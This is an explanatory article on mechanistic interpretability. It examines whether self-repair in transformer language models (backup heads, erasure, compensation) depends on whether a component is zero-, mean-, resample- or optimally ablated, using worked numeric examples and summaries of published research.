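# Zero, mean and resample ablation: does self-repair in language models depend on how a component is removed?

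## What is self-repair, and why might the way a component is removed matter?

Self-repair happens in a neural language model when a researcher removes one component's output and later components change their own outputs in ways that make up for some of the loss. Researchers also call it compensation, backup behaviour or the Hydra effect. It is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Much of that research relies on ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output while the model runs and observes how the prediction changes. Because of self-repair, a small change in the prediction doesn't show that the component was unimportant, since it may contribute a lot when the model runs normally.

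An ablation has to replace a component's output with something. Some researchers use zeros, some use the component's average output, and some use its output on another text. The component may never produce zeros or its average on real text, so some of the observed repair may be only a reaction to an unusual input.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result back in. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and most later work uses it.

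Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which moves information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

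After the last layer, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. A final matrix then turns the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit of the correct next token is very nearly a sum too. Write C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ for the outputs of the components, S for the normalisation factor, and w for the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct token's logit. Then, up to a constant,

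logit = w · (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / S = w·C₁/S + w·C₂/S + … + w·Cₙ/S.

Each term on the right belongs to one component, and self-repair is a statement about how these terms change.

### Direct effect, total effect and the self-repair formula

The term w·C/S is the component's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit with all later components held fixed. Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A head might write something into the residual stream that directly raises the logit of "Paris", and this counts towards its direct effect. It might also write something that affects the logit only because a later MLP layer uses it to find the answer, and this doesn't count.

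The total effect includes both the head's direct effect on the logit and its effect through later components. To measure it, a researcher runs the model on the text with nothing replaced (the clean run), runs it again with the head ablated, lets every later component recompute its output, and records the change in the logit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depended on it.

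The gap between the two quantities gives the measure of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Once the head is ablated its direct effect is about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing else in the network reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5 as well. It falls by only 0.2, and self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Something after the head has supplied 0.3 logits that were not there before.

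When measuring self-repair, Rushing and Nanda first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities. They also hold S at its clean-run value when they compute direct effects, so the self-repair figure includes any change in S during the ablated run as well as the changes in heads and MLP layers.

The figure can also be negative. If a head was lowering the correct token's logit, removing the head raises the logit. Later components may then bring it back down, which is still repair, but the figure is negative. If the head was raising the logit and the figure is negative, later components have lowered the logit further after the removal. Rushing and Nanda treat this second case as downstream breakage rather than self-repair.

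Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they took ten of the heads that retrieve the right name and damaged them by deliberately rounding their weights crudely, to four bits. The heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the difference itself fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16 logits, about two thirds of the damage. The heads were still running, so compensation does not require deleting them. However, such crude rounding may well have produced head outputs that the intact model never produces.

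### Redundancy and compensation

A small total effect can have more than one cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, the bottle would still have broken had either one of them not thrown. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's misses because the bottle is already broken. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have broken, but only because Billy's rock would then have hit it. This is preemption, and it is how Mueller classifies the backup heads of language models, which contribute little until another head is ablated.

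Overdetermination corresponds to passive redundancy, in which other components already supply the same signal and continue to supply it unchanged. In compensation, other components change their output because of the ablation. The table shows three invented networks in which ablating a head lowers the correct token's logit from 2.0 to 1.7. All figures are in logits, and the replacement is assumed to have no direct effect of its own.

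| | Head's direct effect | All other components, clean run | All other components, head ablated | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Backup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Someone who saw only the fall of 0.3 could not tell the three networks apart. In the first network, the head was one modest contributor among many, and the fall accurately measures its contribution. In the second, the head made half the total contribution, and when it was removed, a later head's contribution rose from zero to 0.7.

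The third network uses figures from Rushing and Nanda. The head contributes 1.0 logits, and a later component that responds to it contributes −0.7, partly cancelling it. This is called erasure. Removing the head also removes the cancelling, so 0.7 logits return although no component has taken over the head's job. The self-repair formula separates redundancy from the other two cases, but it gives backup and erasure the same score. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to record each later component's contribution in both runs.

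McGrath and colleagues express the contrast with the equation y = x + f, where x is the component under study and f is everything that responds to it. If f always equals −x, the output y is always zero. If f is zero while x is intact and takes x's old value once x is removed, y keeps its original value. In both cases, the total effect of removing x is zero.

Redundancy can also be hidden further upstream. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off. If either neuron alone drives the third to 95% of its maximum and both together drive it to 100%, removing one lowers the third's response by only 5%, so both look nearly useless. Removing both lowers it far more than the two single removals combined. But removing a head and its backup together gives the same pattern, so joint ablation alone cannot distinguish redundancy from compensation. Mueller adds that overdetermination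 in this strict sense had not been demonstrated in large language models, where several causes of one effect usually add up and each makes a measurable difference.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component on every score that examines components one at a time in the intact network. The backup can be detected only after another component has been removed. Researchers therefore have to ablate components to find backups, and have to trust that what they see afterward comes from the model and is not an artifact of the ablation.

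### A spare mechanism or a strange input

Training adjusts a model's weights using the internal states that arise from real text. It does not directly optimise how the network behaves when a head's output has been replaced. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation may create activations that no input could produce, and that the network may respond erratically to them. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding that part of it came from the final normalisation, which is just a division, they came to think that many other observed cases might also be by-products of an unnatural state, though they do not conclude that all of them are.

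The suspicion has some force because one proposed explanation for self-repair does not cover every case. The researchers who first reported backup heads, in the small model GPT-2, suggested that the cause was dropout, a training procedure that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so would favor learning backups. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation in a model trained without dropout. This is puzzling because the model appears to use capacity to compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this.

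The same worry applies to other interventions besides ablation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common ways of altering a network's activations push them away from the values that occur naturally. Often this is harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. They call the divergence "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In the example above, the 0.3 logits of repair might have come through such a pathway, in which case they would not be evidence of how the model normally works.

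Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the interventions that produced the intended answer relied on later neurons running outside their natural range. In a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one trained method on one grammatical task. These interventions aimed to switch an answer rather than delete a component, and the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural. The 0.8% figure is somewhat reassuring, but it does not directly measure self-repair.

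The rival view is that the response to an ablation reveals something real about the network. McGrath and colleagues wrote of "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations". Rushing and Nanda are cautious, but they suggest why a network might self-repair without any training on damage. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads can perform the same task. The first one to perform it leaves a signal that the task is complete, which suppresses the later ones. Ablating the first head also removes the signal, so a later head performs the task. This explanation doesn't depend on the ablation producing a strange input, but it is incomplete, because some heads with basic jobs, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to undergo repair.

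Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, defend a different version of the structural view. They argue that the components which seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one at a fixed strength in the clean run, and that the ablation only removes this opposition. This resembles the erasure row of the table. Gong and colleagues hold instead that the ablation activates a dormant backup. Both accounts treat the response as a property of the model, but neither fully rules out the suspicion, since a single ablation could remove an erasure, activate a backup and also disrupt the network.

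One way to test the suspicion is to vary what goes in the component's place. Three choices dominate the literature:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same component produced on another input.

Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. An average may also be a value the component never produces, whereas a resampled output is one it does produce. If self-repair is mainly a reaction to unusual values, it should therefore shrink under resampling, but much of it should remain if it reflects the model's own structure.

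The comparison is imperfect because an output taken from one text is placed among activations from another, and the combination may be one that no real text would produce. The replacement also directly affects the self-repair calculation. If the borrowed output in Rushing and Nanda's example added 0.1 to the correct token's logit, the head's direct effect would drop by 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the same 0.2 fall in the logit would count as 0.2 of self-repair instead of 0.3.

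## What does each kind of ablation put in a component's place?

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation must substitute some other value. Even leaving the component out amounts to setting its output to zero, because later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains. Any self-repair that researchers then measure is a response to the substitute as well as to the loss of the original output.

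### The formulas

On an input x, a component produces an output C(x). To ablate the component, a researcher runs the model on x, replaces C(x) with another value r, and lets every later component recompute. Each type of ablation uses a different rule for choosing r.

| Ablation | Replacement r | Where r comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nowhere |
| Mean | E[C(u)] | The average over the inputs u in a reference set |
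| Resample | C(x′) | One donor input x′, drawn at random from a reference set |
| Gaussian noise | C(x + ε) | The same input, with random noise ε added to the vectors that represent its tokens |
| Counterfactual patching | C(π(x)) | A donor π(x) that the researcher makes by editing x |

McGrath and colleagues give the rules for zero, mean, noise and resample ablation in this form. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add counterfactual patching. They call an ablation total if r is statistically independent of x, so the replacement contains no information about the particular input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, while noise and counterfactual patching are partial because r still depends on x. In counterfactual patching, r is the component's output on an edited prompt that shares most of its words with the original, so it may still contain useful information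 about x. Noise that is small compared with the activations may have no effect, as Lawrence Chan and colleagues point out in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of how a model works.

Papers use these terms differently. Counterfactual patching is resample ablation with a hand-made donor, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably. Its typical donor is the same sentence with a name changed so that a different next word is correct. "Gaussian" also has more than one meaning. Gong and colleagues use it for a replacement drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the head's real outputs, which involves no noisy input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions that an activation generated this way need not be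 a natural state of the model, even when its mean and covariance match.

### What each ablation deletes and keeps

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two parts:

C(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average over the reference set and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on the input x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and leaves μ in place. Resample ablation also leaves μ in place, but it substitutes the donor's deviation δ(x′) for δ(x).

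Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose mean ablation for this reason in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first reported backup heads. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Some heads copy the right name to the output. Replacing such a head's output with its average over many sentences removes the information about which name it is copying, but keeps the information that it is copying a name. Setting the output to zero removes both. Wang and colleagues worried that later components might rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

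Which information is constant depends on the reference set. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, and the model needs to detect the repetition to find the answer. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name is repeated, which is some of the information the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. They also took a separate average for each template, because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. This technically makes the ablation partial by Li and Janson's definition, since the replacement depends on the template of x.

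Resampling also preserves whatever all the donors have in common. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its heads reads the input only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling this connection therefore changes nothing, so it looks unnecessary. It looks essential when zeroed, because that destroys the position information, but both results are accurate.

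Resample ablation inserts a component's output from a single donor sentence, while mean ablation inserts its average output over hundreds of them. If the donor sentence is about Anna and Tom, a resampled name-copying head will add a strong signal for "Anna" to a sentence about Mary and John. The average contains only a weak signal for each name.

### One later unit, several amounts of repair

These differences can change the measured self-repair even when the network's response follows one fixed rule. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 2 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and adds half of that number to the correct token's logit. A later unit reads the head's output, h, and adds max(0, 3 − h) to the same logit. The table shows what happens on an input where the head outputs 6.

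| Value in the head's place | Head adds | Later unit adds | Logit | Change in direct effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (clean run) | 3 | 0 | 3 | | |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 (resample, donor at 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 (resample, donor at 6) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The network appears to repair the loss completely under zero ablation and not at all under mean ablation. Under resample ablation, the later unit makes up half the loss with a donor at 2, and there is no loss to repair with a donor at 6.

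The later unit follows the same rule for every replacement value. As the replacement falls from 6 to 3, the unit adds nothing, and the logit falls along with the head's contribution. Below 3, the unit gains twice as much as the head loses, so at 0 its gain equals the head's total loss. Repair is therefore perfect under zero ablation only because zero happens to be the point where the two are equal. If the replacement were −1, the unit would add more than the head lost. The unit's contribution of 3 is also larger than the most it adds on real inputs, which is 1.

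The amount of repair also depends on the input. When the head outputs 2, the clean logit is 1 + 1 = 2, and zero ablation raises it to 3. The head's direct effect falls by 1 and the later unit's contribution rises by 2, so the repair is twice the loss.

### The average activation and the average effect

McGrath and colleagues stress that mean ablation and resampling are quite different, though both may use the same reference set. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas repeated resampling inserts many activations in turn and averages their effects. If L(r) is the logit when the replacement is r, mean ablation gives L(E[r]) and resampling gives E[L(r)].

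Mean ablation gives the same logit as the average over resampling when L is linear in r. L isn't linear in the example, so the results differ. Mean ablation inserts 4 and gives a logit of 2, while resampling gives 2 for half of the donors and 3 for the other half, an average of 2.5.

This whole difference appears in the self-repair figure. If the researcher holds the normalisation factor S at its clean-run value, the direct effect is linear in r, so both methods lower it by the same average amount, which is 1 in the example. But the logit falls by 1 under mean ablation and by only 0.5 on average under resampling, so self-repair is 0 with mean ablation and 0.5 with resampling. So if mean ablation and thorough resampling over the same reference set give different self-repair figures, the rest of the network must respond nonlinearly to the component.

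Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant guess at a component's output if the error is squared distance and everything downstream is linear. They conclude that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor guess in real models, which are mostly far from linear.

Averaging percentages can also fail, because the donor at 6 gives a repair of 0 out of a loss of 0, which is undefined as a fraction. It is safer to average the repair and the loss separately and then divide, which here gives 0.5 out of 1.

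### Choosing the donors and the reference set

A description of resample ablation is incomplete unless the researcher says where the donors come from. Rushing and Nanda drew theirs from The Pile, the large and varied text collection used to train the Pythia models. A random passage has little to do with the text under study, so the donor's output adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit. For most heads, the change in direct effect is therefore very nearly the negative of the original direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda often plot the original direct effect instead of the change.

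McGrath and colleagues took donors from the same dataset as their test prompts, a set of factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A donor about another baseball player would still push the model towards "baseball". They consider this leftover contribution negligible if the donors are well chosen.

Closely matched donors can have a large direct effect of their own. Suppose that in the IOI sentence, a name-copying head contributes 1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zero ablation reduces this contribution to 0, and resampling from a sentence about three other people reduces it to roughly 0. But if the donor is the same sentence with the roles swapped ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the head writes "John" and contributes −1. The direct effect then falls by 2 instead of 1, so the rest of the network has twice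 as much to repair.

The output borrowed from a matched donor fits the grammar and word order of the sentence around it. But somebody has to construct matched donors, and Li and Janson note that this may be difficult or impossible for more general behaviours. Some benchmarks choose the donors in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one, MIB, which assigns a fixed counterfactual input to every test input. This makes results comparable between research groups, though they all depend on the same pairings.

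#### Token positions

A component writes a separate vector at every token position, so the researcher must also choose which positions to overwrite and which positions the replacements may come from. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Li and Janson replaced a component's output at every position except the first. They treated the first position as part of the model's structure because it holds the same padding token in every input and attention heads may read from it when nothing else in the text stands out.

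For mean ablation, they computed a separate average at each position from 20,000 samples. When prompts differ in length, there may be only one long enough to reach the last position. The average there is then that prompt's own activation, so the ablation removes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For resampling, they cut donor prompts that were too long and padded the beginning of those that were too short.

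For mean ablation, Gong and colleagues averaged each head's output over every position in 96 IOI prompts, and for resampling they drew a single output from any position in any prompt. The resampled value that replaces a head's output on the last word may therefore come from a comma in another sentence. The head does produce that value on real text, but perhaps never at the end of a sentence like the one being tested.

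#### The number of draws

Resample ablation gives erratic results with a single donor. McGrath and colleagues used 15 donors per prompt and found that the ablated layer's direct effect varied substantially between them. It averaged close to zero but could be far from zero for any one donor, so they recommend a reasonably large sample.

The size of the reference set matters for mean ablation too. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger sets, replacing everything outside the group of heads that Wang and colleagues identified. More of the model's preference for the right name survived as the number of sentences in the average increased.

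Gong and colleagues drew one replacement per head and kept it the same whether or not another head was ablated, so differences between random draws cannot be mistaken for a change in the head's importance. But they did not test whether another draw would have given the same result.

#### Several components at once

A researcher who removes a head together with its backup must use either one donor for both or a separate donor for each. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* treats these as different procedures, although both draw from the same source. Two name-copying heads would both write "Anna" if they shared a donor, but with separate donors one might write "Anna" and the other "Peter", which may rarely happen on real text.

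The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* calls both options reasonable and says that they test slightly different hypotheses. By default, parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant share a donor if they feed into the same later computation. This is meant to preserve some of the usual correlations between that computation's inputs, though the appendix says it is unclear which correlations matter.

Ahmad and colleagues' more basic complaint is that in all these methods the data, not the experimenter, determine how strongly each ablation disturbs the model.

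### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping every activation that, according to the explanation, can be swapped without harm. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. To decide what to swap in, the method's developers first asked what it means to say that a component doesn't matter.

Saying that a component doesn't matter could mean that the model never uses its output. Replacing the output with enormous numbers would then have no effect, but doing this to a real model destroys its behaviour. Redwood Research proposes a weaker claim, that the model may depend on the output having its usual range and shape but doesn't depend on the information it carries about the current input. Resampling tests this weaker claim because the replacement has the usual properties of the component's outputs but no connection to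 the correct answer.

The developers raise three objections to zero and mean ablation. The first is that both take the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way. For example, if a component's outputs lie on a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle.

The second is that the effect on performance can be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and setting an irrelevant component to its mean, a value that never came up in training, happens to raise the predictions. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low.

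The third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model may need. The example given is directly relevant to self-repair. A model has three modules, was trained with dropout, and normally uses the first two modules. When dropout switches off the second, the third takes over and does almost as well. Setting the second module's output to zero has the same effect on the model as dropout, so the third module takes over, performance barely changes, and the second module seems useless. Resampling the second module's output doesn't trigger the takeover. The model keeps using that output, which is now wrong, and performs much worse.

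The example, which the appendix describes as somewhat unrealistic, is meant to show that zero ablation hides the second module's importance. But it also gives a reason to use zero ablation when looking for backups, because the third module is a real backup produced by training and only zero ablation reveals it. A model that shows no self-repair under resample ablation may therefore still have backups that respond only when an output is missing.

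McGrath and colleagues also prefer resample ablation, but more cautiously, calling it "probably the most principled" option. Zero ablation is the simplest to implement, but a network trained without dropout of whole layers has typically never run with a layer that outputs zeros. Resampled values are ones the network really produced, so they are more likely to preserve oddities of real activations, such as the few dimensions in which large models have extremely large values. They add that choosing the donors gives the researcher some control. If all the donors are factual prompts, for example, an ablation cannot change the output merely by making the text look like something other than a factual prompt.

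### Is one kind of ablation correct?

The main objection to resampling is that it gives the model false information as well as removing true information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 50%. Inserting the component's output from the other input makes the model give the wrong label a probability of 100%. The measured damage is then infinite on the usual scale, which penalises confident errors, and most of it comes from the false information. To keep such effects small, they propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

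The objection is weaker for the self-repair formula than for measures of overall error, because the formula uses only the correct token's logit, so a rise in one wrong answer's logit doesn't directly affect the result. But the false signal may still affect later components. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, later heads contribute less once they receive the signal that a task is complete. A donor from the same task could supply that signal along with the wrong name, so resampling might suppress compensation that would have occurred if the head had written nothing. Donors from unrelated text would be less likely to do this.

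Miller and colleagues reject the idea of a default method because "the ablation partly determines the task." Researchers need zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that recognition for granted and ask only how the model picks the right name.

Both Redwood Research and Li and Janson might accept much of this. They disagree mainly about which question to ask. Redwood Research uses resampling because it asks whether the component's information matters, while Li and Janson use their best constant because they ask how well the model could do without the component.

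Some researchers choose zero ablation despite knowing its faults. *Thinking Sparks!* measured how benchmark scores changed when certain heads were removed from reasoning models. In preliminary trials, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the main experiments used zero ablation. The paper treats a large drop in score as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what they do in normal operation.

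How much the choice matters also depends on how much of the model the researcher replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the results of zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven percentage points of each other when a small set of important components was removed. When everything except those components was replaced, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled outputs. Self-repair experiments usually remove a single head or layer, which is closer to the first case. But these percentages count surviving predictions, and two methods that leave the same logit can still give different values for self-repair. In the two-valued example above, zero ablation and a donor at 6 both leave the logit at 3, but self-repair is 3 in one case and 0 in the other.

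## When does an ablation take the network off its distribution?

A network's distribution is the set of internal states it produces on real text, together with how often each occurs. An ablation can take the network outside this distribution in two ways. It can insert an off-distribution value, which the component never or almost never produces. It can also create an off-distribution combination, in which each activation occurs on some real input but no real input produces them all together.

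Zero and mean ablation can create both off-distribution values and off-distribution combinations of values. Resample ablation avoids off-distribution values but can still create off-distribution combinations, because everything around the replacement still comes from the original input.

### Off-distribution values

How unusual a zero activation is depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the units most involved in judging grammar. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were within about a thousandth of zero, and the two ablations did nearly the same damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the drops in accuracy. In GPT-2, where many averages differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Backup heads were first found in GPT-2, so the choice between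 zero and mean ablation matters more for that work than for work on many later models.

An average near zero doesn't make zero natural, however, since a unit may never produce its own average.

Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement on a single scale. They take two matched inputs on which a unit outputs different values. The unit's clean value sits at +1, its value on the other input at −1, and the midpoint between them at 0. A replacement v then sits at

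λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the other input's value minus the clean value. Suppose the unit outputs 4 on the clean input and 5 on the other. The midpoint is 4.5, Δ is 1, and zero sits at λ = 9. Zeroing the unit therefore does not remove the distinction between the two inputs. It pushes the unit nine times as far from the midpoint as its clean value, and in the same direction. Ahmad and colleagues report that units specialised for a task rarely rest at zero.

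A resampled value can be just as far from the unit's usual values on the task. If the donors are passages of general text on which this unit is usually near zero, the average replacement is again near 9, with some noise around it. The unit did produce those values on the donor passages, but perhaps never on the task under study.

### Off-distribution combinations

Grant and colleagues give a small example in which natural values combine badly. A model computes

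y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and answers according to the sign of y. On every real input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. On one input all four values are 1, and y is 1. On another they are 3, 3, −1 and −1, and y is −1. Moving h₂ from the second input to the first gives 1, 3, 1 and 1, and y becomes −1.

On real inputs, h₂ sometimes takes the value 3, but never when h₁ is 1. The answer has also switched to the donor's, so a researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the answer, even though it has no net effect on real inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but partial cancellation does occur in language models, as in erasure.

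They also prove a result about swapping coordinates between natural states. Every swap gives another natural state only if the coordinates' values occur in every possible combination. A disc of radius 1 fails this condition. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The same argument applies if each coordinate stands for a whole component.

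Transformers are far from meeting this condition. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that would almost never occur naturally. Statisticians who remove an input feature from a model sometimes avoid this problem by drawing a replacement that fits the remaining features. Inside a network, such a draw would return nearly the original value, so the ablation would remove almost nothing. Researchers who want to delete a component's information therefore have to accept some mismatch between the replacement and the other activations.

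The mismatch does not always matter much. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the effect of a component's output in two contexts. Write Y(x, C(x′)) for the result of running the model on x with the component's output taken from x′. Their interaction term is

INT = [Y(x, C(x)) − Y(x, C(x′))] − [Y(x′, C(x)) − Y(x′, C(x′))].

The first bracket is the effect of the swap when the rest of the model runs on the original input, and the second is the effect when the rest runs on the donor input. If the component's contribution didn't depend on what the rest of the model computes, the brackets would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

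They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far the rest of the residual stream moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear apart from a constant, the interaction is zero however far they move. Closely matched donors help because changing one word moves both the component's output and the rest of the stream less, which lowers the bound. In GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's output from its clean value towards the donor's. The interaction can also change which components look important.

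A large interaction does not prove that there is an artifact, because a real backup that switches on only below some threshold also responds nonlinearly and would add to the interaction.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson attribute the damage from an ablation to deletion, which removes information that the original output carried about the input, and spoofing, in which the replacement inserts other information. A spoofed model may process the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive contradictory signals and respond in a way it never did in training.

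An off-distribution combination can produce contradictory signals, but spoofing differs from leaving the distribution. A strange replacement does not spoof anything if it leads to the same later computation as the original. A replacement can also spoof the model, making it behave as if it had read another text, without creating any unnatural state.

To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant

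a* = the value of a that minimises g(a),

where g(a) is the average loss over the task's inputs when a takes the component's place. The loss measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's. The intact model has zero loss by this definition, so g(a) is also the loss gap, meaning the damage that the ablation does.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a*. Any such replacement is a fixed or random value R, and its expected loss gap is the average of g(R). Since g(R) is at least g(a*) for every possible value of R, the average is too. This covers zero and mean ablation, where R is fixed, and resample ablation, where R is random. The proof doesn't extend to counterfactual patching, where the donor depends on the input.

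Li and Janson found a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Average loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual patching | 88.9% | 0.0296 |
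| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as ablation with the best constant, resampling nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation even though it inserts only values that the component actually produces.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error. Mean ablation then increases the loss by the variance of the component's contribution. Using a random donor increases it by twice the variance, because the donor's deviation from the average adds to the error from losing the original deviation. The extra damage comes entirely from the donor's misleading signal, and no unusual internal state is involved. The medians in the table differ by a factor of about 1.9, which is close to 2, but Li and Janson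 did not use squared error, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The best constant may also be unnatural, because gradient descent can find a vector that the head never outputs but that does little harm. Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond the optimal gap to spoofing. For resampling, this excess is about 82% of the total damage for the median component. They do not treat the remainder as pure deletion, because every possible replacement may convey some information.

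### Excess damage is not a measure of false repair

The loss gap shows only the net result of spoofing, which adds damage, and self-repair, which hides it. A large gap could come from heavy spoofing, weak self-repair, or both, so we can't conclude that 82% of the self-repair under resampling is an artifact.

In the two-valued network from the previous section, a later unit adds max(0, 3 − h) to the logit when the head outputs h. This network shows that damage and repair need not agree. The table gives the squared error in the logit, averaged over both inputs, and the self-repair on the input where the head outputs 6.

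| Value in the head's place | Average squared error | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 at random (resampling) | 0.5 | 0.5 on average |
| 5 (optimal) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 (also optimal) | 0.25 | 2 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation do the same damage here, yet their self-repair figures differ widely. Two constants, 5 and 1, tie for optimal, and the head produces neither. Replacing the head's output with 5 leaves the later unit inactive, while replacing it with 1 causes that unit to make up most of the loss. Since optimal ablation selects a value that preserves the output, it may select one that activates a backup. It is a good way to measure how well the model could do without a component, but it does not provide a baseline free of compensation.

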